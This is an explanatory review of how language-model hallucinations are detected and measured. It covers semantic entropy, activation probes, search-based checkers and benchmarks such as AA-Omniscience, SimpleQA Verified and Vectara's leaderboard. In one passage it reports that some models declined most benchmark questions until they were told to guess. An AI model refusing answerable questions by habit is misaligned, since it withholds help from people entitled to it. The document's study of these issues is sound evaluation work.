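Many checkers fail when a claim depends on several passages because of how they select evidence. For example, the memo supports the claim "Priya Nair will run the Sydney office," but its last sentence refers only to "the office" and its first sentence does not mention Nair. A checker that scores each sentence alone may reject the claim. Giving the checker the whole memo solves the problem, but a 300-page file may not fit in its input, and the relevant passages may be far apart. *MiniCheck* assumes that a single document can support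 each claim, and Tang, Laban and Durrett acknowledge that their test data do not require combining widely separated evidence.

*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) checks each claim against overlapping windows of sentences from the context, then against the whole context. *GRACE* (2026) is a benchmark that labels each step of a model's written reasoning by whether the context supports it. A checker that examines only the conclusion may miss an earlier misreading of the source if the conclusion still looks plausible.

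Internal detectors have no obvious advantage in judging inferences from the supplied text. A sound inference may resemble none of the passages it rests on, which lowers ReDeEP's context score, and it may need more processing in the late layers, which raises LUMINA's memory score. Yeh and colleagues report that their detector's remaining errors usually came from tasks that needed more reasoning.

Arithmetic is a special case of inference. If a report gives revenue of $40 million one year and $46 million the next, it supports "revenue grew by 15 percent" and contradicts "revenue grew by 12 percent". Neither percentage appears in the report, and an entailment model or similarity measure would score the two sentences almost the same. On Tan and colleagues' questions about financial reports, GPT-4.1 found only 40 percent of the labelled errors in GPT-4.1 mini's answers, and GPT-5 found 66 percent.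 These results are only a rough indication of how hard numerical errors are to detect, because some of the errors were not numerical and some labels were probably wrong. It is safer to check figures with a program that extracts the numbers and redoes the calculation.

A detector can work perfectly and still mislead when the source is wrong. Given the office memo, an entailment model would pass "Sydney, the capital of Australia" and flag "Canberra". An internal detector would probably do the same, since a model that copies the memo's mistake is using the memo heavily. Sun and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues both assume that the retrieved documents are correct. Finding a false statement in a document requires evidence from outside it.

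## Detecting errors from memory when there is no text to check against

When a user asks a chatbot for someone's birthday and supplies no document, a checker has no source to compare the answer with. The checker can submit the same question again and test whether the answers agree, which requires only the chatbot's output. It can examine the model's internal activity, which requires access to the weights. Or it can search for outside evidence, which usually takes the most resources.

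### Asking the same question again

An invented fact tends to change from one attempt to the next, as DeepSeek-V3's three wrong birthdays for Adam Kalai did. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a detector on this tendency. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and then 20 more passages on each subject with more randomness in the sampling. A second model compared each sentence of the original with each of the new passages. The score for sentence $i$ is

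$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n ,$$

where $x_i^n$ is 0 if new passage $n$ supports the sentence, 1 if it does not, and 0.5 if the second model gives no clear verdict. A sentence that 18 of the 20 passages fail to support scores 0.9 and is probably false.

Detectors were scored by average precision, which is the share of flags that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Ranking the sentences at random would score 73 percent, because annotators found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences. Ranking them by GPT-3's average token probabilities scored 83 percent. Comparing the passages scored 92.5 percent with an entailment model and 93.4 percent with ChatGPT. The task was much harder when GPT-3 had invented only part of a passage. For completely wrong sentences in such passages, ChatGPT scored 53 percent, against 30 percent for random ranking.

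The ChatGPT version checked about eight sentences per passage against 20 new passages each, or about 160 comparisons. With four new passages instead of 20, the correlation with human ratings of whole passages fell only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) applies the same idea to individual facts.

### Semantic entropy

Ten answers can differ in wording and still agree, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses three steps to measure how much the answers disagree in meaning.

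1. Ask the model the question ten times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
2. Sort the answers into groups. An answer joins a group if it and the group's first member imply each other, given the question. Otherwise it starts a new group. An entailment model or a general language model makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability of each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

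If $P(c \mid x)$ is the probability that an answer to question $x$ falls in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in each group. A "discrete" version uses only the share of the ten answers that fall in each group, so it works on a chatbot that provides text but no probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

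Suppose that seven of ten answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete version gives

$$SE = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 \text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score $\ln 10$, or 2.30. If all ten answers mean Sydney, there is one group with probability 1, and the entropy is $-1 \ln 1 = 0$. Ten answers of Canberra would also score 0. The 0.80 does not depend on which city got the seven answers, either. Semantic entropy measures how settled the model's answer is, and treating a settled answer as a true one is an extra assumption.

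The assumption often holds. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with no supporting passages. Entropy over wordings reached 0.691, and asking the model whether its own answer was true reached 0.698. Some of the method's mistakes come from how it groups answers. When asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered 1998 and sometimes 1 October 1998. The year does not imply the day, so the method put these answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

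A long answer makes many claims, and a second attempt may cover different ones. Farquhar and colleagues split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three times, and they computed the entropy over those answers and the original claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a simpler method, which generates 25 new answers to the whole prompt, sorts them by whether they support a claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy over those three groups. If all 25 answers contradicted the claim, they would form one group and the entropy would be zero, the same as if all 25 supported it.

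Several researchers have tried to reduce the computation that repeated sampling requires. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy with less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) predicts it from the model's activations without repeated sampling. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) uses the average and maximum uncertainty per token in a single answer. On eight sets of questions, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that sample many answers. The token probabilities of one answer therefore seem to contain much of the information that repeated sampling provides.

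### Errors that never vary

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked which protein variant the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D. They exclude errors that a model repeats consistently, such as a misconception learned from its training data.

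Consistent errors are not rare. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, Li, Dai and Li (2026) drew ten answers per question from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model and found that all ten were identical for about 12 percent of its hallucinations. They then fine-tuned models on several wordings of each correct answer to try to make wrong answers vary in meaning. On trivia questions, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.73 to 0.84. Fine-tuning without the varied wordings raised it to 0.80, so the variety accounts for only part of the gain.

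Post-training appears to make consistent errors more common. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as confident if the geometric mean probability of the answer's tokens was at least 0.95. Instruction-tuned models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as their base versions. In Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 50 to 1,768. When the researchers drew ten more answers to the questions behind these errors, 68.4 percent of the errors recurred as the same false name. Confident errors still made up only about 5 to 16 percent of the instruction-tuned models' wrong answers.

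In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51, close to chance, on instruction-tuned ones. That is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues got using only chat and instruction-tuned models, or the 0.66 to 0.78 that Li and colleagues got before any extra fine-tuning. One possible explanation is that Huang and colleagues drew their repeated samples for the confident errors. Answers selected for confidence show little disagreement for semantic entropy to measure, so the 0.51 may apply only to that group.

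Semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and token probabilities all depend only on how the model distributes probability over possible outputs. If a model asked for Australia's capital puts nearly all the probability on "Sydney", the distribution has the same shape as when it correctly puts nearly all of it on "Canberra". Better sampling or grouping cannot distinguish these cases, so a detector must use the model's activations or outside evidence.

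### Probes on the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations. Azaria and Mitchell trained an early one in 2023 to predict whether a sentence was true. Such probes often work well on questions like those they were trained on but worse on others. *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) explains that information about truth is mixed up with details of the subject, so a probe may learn the wrong pattern. It addresses this by adding the question "Is the above statement correct?" before reading the activations.

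Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that look for false entities in long answers, such as invented names, dates and citations. They chose entities because each has a clear start and end in the text. They asked models for detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, publications and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. The last two labels both counted as hallucinated, and every token took its entity's label.

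The probe computes, for each token $i$,

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the model's activation vector near its last layer, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are what the probe learns, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong, so the training increasingly rewards the probe for finding one bad token in a false entity. A stronger version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's own weights. These can change what the model writes, although a penalty during training kept the changes small.

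The table gives AUROC figures for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (none in training) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics problems (none in training) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes' advantage over semantic entropy is largest on long answers. On trivia with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe scored 0.92, compared with 0.91 for semantic entropy and 0.94 for plain token entropy. Even the best probe is not very reliable. On long factual answers, it finds 72 percent of false entities at a threshold that wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. Obeso and colleagues also tested a system that stopped and abstained whenever the probe's score was too high. To reduce hallucinations meaningfully, it lost about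 half of its correct answers.

The probes also worked on text from other models. A probe trained on one of five models typically had an AUROC on another model's answers within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. Someone with an open model could therefore monitor a closed one, as Tan and colleagues did when they used Qwen to check GPT-4.1 mini. As in that case, the probe may detect how well an answer fits the knowledge stored in the model that processes it, rather than in the model that wrote it. Consistent with this, probes on larger models did better, and all the probes did better on answers written by smaller models.

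### Searching for evidence

Search-based checkers such as FActScore (Min et al., 2023) and SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) split a long answer into separate claims, retrieve evidence for each one and judge whether the evidence supports it. The last step is the same as checking a claim against a supplied text, except that search results replace the text. Because this evidence comes from outside any model, these checkers can catch an error that the model repeats every time, provided the search finds the right page.

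Obeso and colleagues note that checking a single sentence by search can involve tens of claims, each needing several searches and calls to a language model. At ten claims per sentence and two searches per claim, a ten-sentence answer would take 200 searches. That may be acceptable for evaluating a model or checking a report before publication, but it is too slow for a chatbot that has to reply within seconds. Probes run during generation and add almost no computation, which is why Obeso and colleagues used search only to label their training data.

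Their labelling system, Claude with web search, also makes mistakes. They planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, and it found 81 percent of them but also flagged 16 percent of the entities they had left unchanged. At those rates, if one entity in ten were false, nearly two thirds of the flags would be false alarms. On real answers, a human annotator agreed with the system's labels in 84 percent of 50 cases. The probes' scores partly measure agreement with these imperfect labels.

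Some errors occur because the search engine misses the relevant page, and others because the language model misreads the page it is given. Counting "insufficient information" as hallucinated also penalises true statements about obscure people, because it treats unverified claims as false.

Manakul and colleagues directly compared outside evidence with repeated answers by replacing the 20 new passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article and keeping ChatGPT as the checker. The correlation with human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Average precision rose from 53 to 65 percent for completely wrong sentences in partly invented passages, but hardly changed over all false sentences. The checker always received the right article, so the test shows the benefit of good evidence without the errors of a real search.

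### Testing whether another wording brings out the answer

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that researchers have been mixing different errors in one score. They examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35 percent defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40 percent counted any factual error, and the rest were about unfaithful or inconsistent output. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work did so.

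Their alternative starts with a re-elicitation test. When a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning or adding hints, and varying the instructions and sampling settings. They then assign one of three labels based on the results.

- **Semantic illusion:** at least one of the variations produces the correct answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** no variation produces the correct answer, but the model says at least once that it is unsure or doesn't know.
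- **Confabulation:** the model is wrong every time and never expresses uncertainty.

Only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. For example, people readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, even though they know the ark was Noah's.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" differently from Farquhar and colleagues, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Farquhar and colleagues require the answer to be arbitrary, while Kim and colleagues require it to be wrong under every variation, whether or not it changes. Semantic entropy would detect a model that gave a different wrong birthday each time, which counts as confabulation in both senses, but would miss one that always gave the same wrong birthday, which counts only in Kim and colleagues' sense.

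The full test used 30 paraphrases, three instructions and five sampling settings, or 450 combinations per question. Kim and colleagues found that about ten paraphrases were enough for stable labels. Those labels agreed with the labels from all 30 at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They recommend using ten paraphrases with little or no randomness in the sampling. To check whether the paraphrases gave away the answers, they measured how much each one changed the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The average change was near zero for both kinds of hallucination.

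The labels still depend on the prompts the researchers used. Trying another paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse, so the confabulation rate is an upper limit on what the model cannot recall. Instructions affect the labels even more. With the model's weights unchanged, adding an instruction that invited it to say "I don't know" reduced confabulations from 36 to 4 percent of the wrong answers, because the model expressed uncertainty in most of those cases instead.

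A lucky guess can also be mistaken for knowledge. If a model picked at random among 100 plausible answers, it would almost certainly be right at least once in 450 independent attempts, and the error would count as a semantic illusion. In ten attempts, the chance would be about 10 percent. Random guessing at that rate can't explain most of the results, since the median semantic illusion was answered correctly in 13 percent of the variations for Llama 3.1 8B and 17 percent for Gemma 3 12B. But half of the cases fall below those medians, and some of them are weak evidence that the model knows the answer.

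### How 14 methods did on each kind of error

Kim and colleagues then re-evaluated 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on those two models, using trivia and SimpleQA questions. The methods received only the original questions, not the labels. The table shows average results for the seven methods that rely on a measure of uncertainty. "Corrected" is the share of detected errors that the method turned into correct answers.

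| Label | "I don't know" invited when labelling | Share of wrong answers | Missed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | No | 62% | 36% | 30% |
| Semantic illusion | Yes | 64% | 36% | 30% |
| Confabulation | No | 36% | 34% | 4% |
| Confabulation | Yes | 4% | 50% | 2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | No | 2% | 23% | 0% |
| Expressed uncertainty | Yes | 32% | 31% | 0.4% |

The detectors missed expressed uncertainty least often, although it is the only kind of error users can recognise without help. A detector can therefore get a good overall score largely by flagging answers where the model would express uncertainty if prompted to.

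Confabulations were harder to detect than semantic illusions only when the labelling included the invitation to say "I don't know". This is probably because the group labelled without the invitation was larger and included many arbitrary guesses, which uncertainty measures can catch. The invitation moved these guesses into the expressed uncertainty category and left the few errors that the model asserted under every condition. The detectors missed 50 percent of those, but this figure is rough because results varied widely between methods (the standard deviation was 34 points) and the group contained only 4 percent of the wrong answers.

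The difference in correction was larger and appeared with both sets of labels. The seven methods corrected about 30 percent of the semantic illusions they detected and almost none of the confabulations. Methods that supplied external knowledge corrected about 20 percent of confabulations, still a smaller share than for semantic illusions, perhaps because they often supplied the wrong facts. The gap also appeared in methods that do no rewording, such as those that change how the model picks its next token, so defining a confabulation as an error that no rewording fixes does not fully explain it.

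Kim and colleagues conclude that researchers should try rephrasing a question before adding a search system. In 15 percent of the 91 papers, researchers concluded that a model needed external knowledge, but most of them had never tested whether another wording would bring out the answer.

### Do internal signals catch what repetition misses?

In the same experiments, detectors that use internal activations found confabulations better than those based on the model's stated confidence or on agreement between answers. They also found confabulations better than they found semantic illusions. A plausible reason is that two internal states can lead to the same answer with the same high probability, yet differ in other ways. For example, the familiarity signals that Ferrando and colleagues found might differ between a name that is common in the training data and one that is rare.

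The comparison is limited because it involved few methods and some of them belonged to two groups. *The Alignment Paradox* also reports evidence against a general internal warning. Huang and colleagues converted each layer's activity into a prediction of the next token and compared confident correct answers with confident wrong ones. In both cases, the final choice emerged only in roughly the last 15 percent of the layers, with the same sharp rise in confidence. When the answer was wrong, the correct name usually ranked far from the top. This shows that the model did not start towards the right answer and then switch to a wrong one. It does not rule out an internal sign of unreliability, because the method shows only which word each layer favours, whereas a trained probe can use any pattern in the activations.

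*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that have little connection with the subject of the question from errors driven by a strong but misleading association with it. The second kind looks much like correct recall internally, which suggests that probes will fail to detect it. On Llama, the AUROC of detectors that use internal signals fell to between 0.48 and 0.69 for these errors. The paper concludes that internal signals mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Hu and colleagues' questions about pairs of scientists produced similar errors, and semantic entropy barely beat chance at detecting them. Outside evidence is a safer check for errors of this kind.

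### Can one detector cover both kinds of error?

An entailment model or LLM judge can check for both context-unfaithful and parametric hallucinations, because it only compares two texts. Manakul and colleagues' checker worked whether it compared a GPT-3 passage with other passages GPT-3 had generated or with a Wikipedia paragraph, and it could also use an office memo.

Probes transfer less well from short answers to long ones than the other way round. Those that Obeso and colleagues trained on long answers scored within 0.05 AUROC of specialised probes on short answers, but those trained on short answers scored about 0.10 below specialised probes on long answers. The result on mathematics suggests that the probes learn to detect more than invented names. But they were not designed to find contradictions of a supplied document, or false relations between real entities, such as crediting Conor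 McGregor with José Aldo's title defence.

The two kinds of detector should disagree on some answers. Given the memo that wrongly calls Sydney the capital, a probe for factual errors should flag "Sydney, the capital of Australia" and pass "Canberra", while a detector of unfaithfulness should do the opposite. A single detector trained on both sets of labels would have to learn which standard applies, so a system that needs both checks should report a separate score for each.

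## How often each error occurs, task by task

Benchmarks, like detectors, usually test for one kind of error. Some count answers that are not supported by a document given to the model. Others count false answers to factual questions asked without a document. Both kinds report a "hallucination rate", but they calculate it so differently that a model with a rate of 69 percent on one benchmark can be about as useful as a model with a rate of 4 percent on another.

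### How AA-Omniscience scores recall

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark called *AA-Omniscience*. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed it to measure whether models can recall specialised facts and whether they decline to answer when they can't. The first version had 6,000 questions in six fields, including business, health, law and software engineering. An AI agent wrote the questions from academic and industry sources.

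The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy. The company publishes some questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points on average, so there is little sign that models have memorised the public ones.

Suppose a model gives $C$ correct answers, $W$ wrong ones and $P$ partly correct ones, and declines $N$ questions. Its accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly. The other two measures are

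$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{W+P+N}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{C-W}{C+W+P+N}.$$

The table compares two imaginary models that each face 100 questions and give no partly correct answers. Its last two rows are not part of AA-Omniscience. F1 is the score Google uses for SimpleQA Verified, another recall benchmark.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, declined | 68, 22, 10 | 50, 2, 48 |
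| Accuracy | 68% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 22/32 = 69% | 2/50 = 4% |
| Net score | 68 − 22 = 46 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Share of the answers given that are wrong | 22/90 = 24% | 2/52 = 4% |
| F1 | 72 | 66 |

Model A answers 22 questions in 100 incorrectly, although its hallucination rate is 69 percent. The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it measures how often the model answers anyway when it doesn't have the correct answer.

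A model's hallucination rate can therefore rise when it learns more correct answers. If model A learned the answers to five of the questions it now declines, it would have 73 right, 22 wrong and 5 declined. Its users would be no worse off, but its hallucination rate would rise to 22/27, or 81 percent. A model with very little knowledge can also get a very low rate by declining nearly everything. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1 percent, on one edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience Index*.

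The net score avoids both problems, but it subtracts one right answer for each wrong one, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. That weighting may suit a quiz better than a pharmacy, where mistakes can do serious harm. If a user considers a wrong answer three times as bad as a right answer is good, model A scores 68 − 66 = 2 and model B scores 50 − 6 = 44.

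### The leaders in autumn 2026

The table shows the top three models on each measure in AA-Omniscience v1.1 around the start of November 2026. Reasoning settings are in brackets. Newer models, such as Google's Gemini 4 Neon, have come out since.

| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 68% | Claude Fable 5.1 (xhigh), 67% | Claude Opus 5.5 (xhigh), 66% |
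| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon (high), 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 11% | Command A+, 14% |
| Highest net score | Gemini 4 Carbon (high), 54 | Claude Opus 5.5 (max), 48 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max), 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 is model A, more or less. With 68 percent right and a net score of 46, it must have been wrong on about 22 percent of the questions. (A few of its answers may have come from other Claude models, because Anthropic's servers pass requests flagged for safety to them.)

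Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11 percent imply that it got about 59 questions in 100 right and about 5 wrong. That is roughly 9 fewer right answers than Fable 5.1 and 17 fewer wrong ones. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate but was not in the top three on net score, so it answered at most about 49 percent of questions correctly, which makes it similar to model B with slightly less knowledge.

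Small changes in a model's behaviour can change its hallucination rate substantially. In a test on the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent for Fable 5.1, compared with 63.6 percent for its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy also rose, from 65.4 to 67.2 percent. Together, the hallucination and accuracy rates imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions for Fable 5 and 24 for Fable 5.1. The newer model answered more often, and about half of its additional answers were right, so the net score stayed level.

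OpenAI's models improved more clearly. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the hallucination rate at the highest reasoning setting fell from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely declined a question it could not answer. If it had answered 50 of 100 questions correctly, it would have given 46 wrong answers, while GPT-6 Astra would have answered 54 correctly and given about 23 wrong answers.

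### When the prompt asks for a guess

SimpleQA, the set of short questions on which Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini, has a corrected successor. Google's researchers explain in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) that the original had some wrong reference answers, drew on a narrow range of documents and leaned towards certain topics. Their version has 1,000 questions. Its main score is F1, the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. For 100 questions this simplifies to

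$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{100 + A},$$

where $A$ is the number attempted.

Model A scores higher than model B on F1, 72 to 66, but B has the higher net score. F1 penalizes guessing less. On average, another guess raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is greater than half the current F1. For model B, that threshold is only 33 percent.

The best F1 in September 2025 was 55.6. That December, Google DeepMind's *The FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reported 72.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Both results are a year old, so current models probably do better.

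Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran the same questions separately in its *SimpleQA Verified*, and the results show how much the prompt matters. When Epoch gave the models only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 percent. Epoch reports the share of all questions answered correctly, so Haiku could not have scored above 18 percent, even if it could have answered more of them correctly.

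In August 2026 Epoch therefore began telling models that "This is a guessing game, not a test" and that a wrong answer carried no penalty. It chose the wording after trying nine instructions on 12 models. Across the models it retested, refusals to answer fell from 15 percent of questions to under 1 percent.

The new scores are a fairer comparison of models' factual knowledge, but they are almost no use for measuring how readily a model makes things up. Because the prompt asked for a guess, models now rarely decline to answer, and nearly every response that isn't correct is a wrong answer. Subtracting an Epoch score from 100 therefore doesn't give a hallucination rate. It would count a wrong birthday as a hallucination even though the model was asked to guess and didn't present the date as known.

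SimpleQA scores do not carry over to everyday use, because most users ask easier questions. The benchmark's questions were chosen because they were difficult for GPT-4, and later filtering used the failures of three newer models.

### Errors against a supplied text

Vectara's leaderboard is the best-known measure of how often models misreport a document. In late 2025, the company replaced its 1,000 test articles because the top models' scores had become close together. The new set, which Vectara keeps private, has 7,731 articles, about half simple and half complex. A simple article might be a first-person news story about panic attacks, and a complex one might be a page on start-up settings from a chip's technical manual. Some articles are as long as 32,000 tokens.

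Each model must summarise every article in at most a fifth of its length, using only the information in the article. The prompt also includes the instruction "Do not infer." Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara excludes refusals from this rate and reports them separately, so that a model can't lower its rate unnoticed by declining the difficult articles.

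At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3 percent. Several of the most capable models of the time had much higher rates. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent and did not make the top 25, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 percent. Rates were higher on complex articles and generally rose with article length. Rates on the new articles were much higher than on the old ones, so results from before and after the change are not comparable.

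Vectara counts the summaries that contain at least one false sentence, so a summary with five counts the same as a summary with one. A 3.3 percent rate could therefore mean that one sentence in a few hundred is false.

Vectara runs a second leaderboard based on FaithJudge, which shows the judge other annotated answers about the same source. Tamber and colleagues use it to cover three tasks: summarising, answering questions from retrieved passages, and turning structured data into prose. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives these overall rates for models from that year and earlier.

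| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 9.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| o3-mini (high) | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.7% |

These rates pool all three tasks, so they are less useful for choosing a model for only one of them. A model that summarises news well may still misstate the opening hours in a table.

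Google's FACTS Grounding tests whether models can answer requests using only a long document they are given. It is one of four tests in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0 percent on it (±2.1 points). Vectara's detector classified about 86 percent of the same model's summaries as faithful. The figures come from different tasks and graders, and neither is the model's true rate of faithfulness.

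### A good rank on one error and a poor rank on the other

The other three FACTS tests cover recall, web search and questions about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* keeps the tests separate because a model that summarises well may struggle to answer factual questions from memory, and vice versa. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* lists scores that differ between search and recall. GPT-5 scored 77.7 percent with a search tool but only 55.8 percent from memory. The gap was much smaller for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 83.8 and 76.4 percent.

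Gemini 3 Pro is the clearest example of a model whose results differ between benchmarks. It beat GPT-5 by more than 20 points on recall in FACTS, but in the same few weeks it ranked outside Vectara's top 25.

HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* tested models on both errors. It calls errors about the world "factual" and departures from instructions or supplied text "faithful". The table shows some of the results for models released up to 2025, and higher scores are better.

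| Model | Factual | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 72 | 100 |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 73 | 92 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 64 | 96 |
| Grok 4 | 71 | 80 |
| o3 | 49 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 44 | 96 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro (thinking) | 60 | 84 |
| Doubao 1.5 Pro | 57 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 53 | 80 |

o3 had a perfect score for faithfulness and one of the weaker scores for facts. Grok 4 was close to the best on facts and near the bottom on faithfulness. Across the 17 top-ranked models, the correlation between the two scores is about 0.28, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That figure probably understates the relation, because the school ranked models by the average of the two scores. A model that is weak on one has to be strong on the other to reach the top of such a list.

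The faithfulness test also looks small, because all 17 scores are multiples of four, as they would be with 25 items. If it does have 25, scores of 96 and 100 differ by one answer, and a model that erred on one item in ten would still get a perfect score about 7 percent of the time. GPT-5's score of 100 is therefore compatible with its hallucination rate of more than 10 percent on Vectara's leaderboard, and the difference between the tasks could account for the rest of the gap.

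A model's skill at recalling facts need not match its skill at summarising faithfully, because recall depends on what the model has stored, which tends to grow with its size and training data, while summarising a memo requires almost no stored facts. A small model that copies the memo's sentences will seldom misreport them, and Flash-Lite's first place among Vectara's results is consistent with this. In Bao and colleagues' human-labelled FaithBench summaries, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the second-lowest hallucination rate of ten models, although several of the others were more capable.

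### Do reasoning models stray further from the text?

Most of the models above 10 percent on Vectara's leaderboard write out reasoning before they answer. One explanation is that they infer more: a reasoning model may connect two remarks in an article and report the conclusion, where a simpler model repeats one of the remarks. Vectara's prompt forbids inference, so even a sound conclusion breaks the rules, while an unsound one is also a real error. Many of these cases would fall into the grey zone that Ding and colleagues found in GPT-5's summaries.

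Summary length could contribute too. If each sentence has a 1 percent chance of containing an unsupported claim, and the detector catches every one, 5 percent of five-sentence summaries will fail and 14 percent of fifteen-sentence summaries will. A difference in length alone could therefore produce a gap about as large as the one between Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro. Vectara publishes average summary lengths, which are worth checking before comparing two models on the leaderboard.

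The third possible explanation is that the detector, HHEM, may be harder on some styles than others. Entailment models find it easier to confirm a sentence that closely follows the source than one that combines several passages, as the checkers tested on multi-sentence evidence showed. If HHEM has this weakness, it would penalise the kind of summaries that reasoning models tend to write. Random false alarms can't explain the pattern, since a detector that flagged 10 percent of all sound summaries could not have given any model a rate of 3.3 percent. Vectara also sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in the leaderboard, though not an obvious one in which models come out on top.

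FaithJudge gives some support to this suspicion. On its leaderboard, the reasoning models Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had lower hallucination rates than the non-reasoning models GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. But these are different models on different documents, so the contrast could have other causes.

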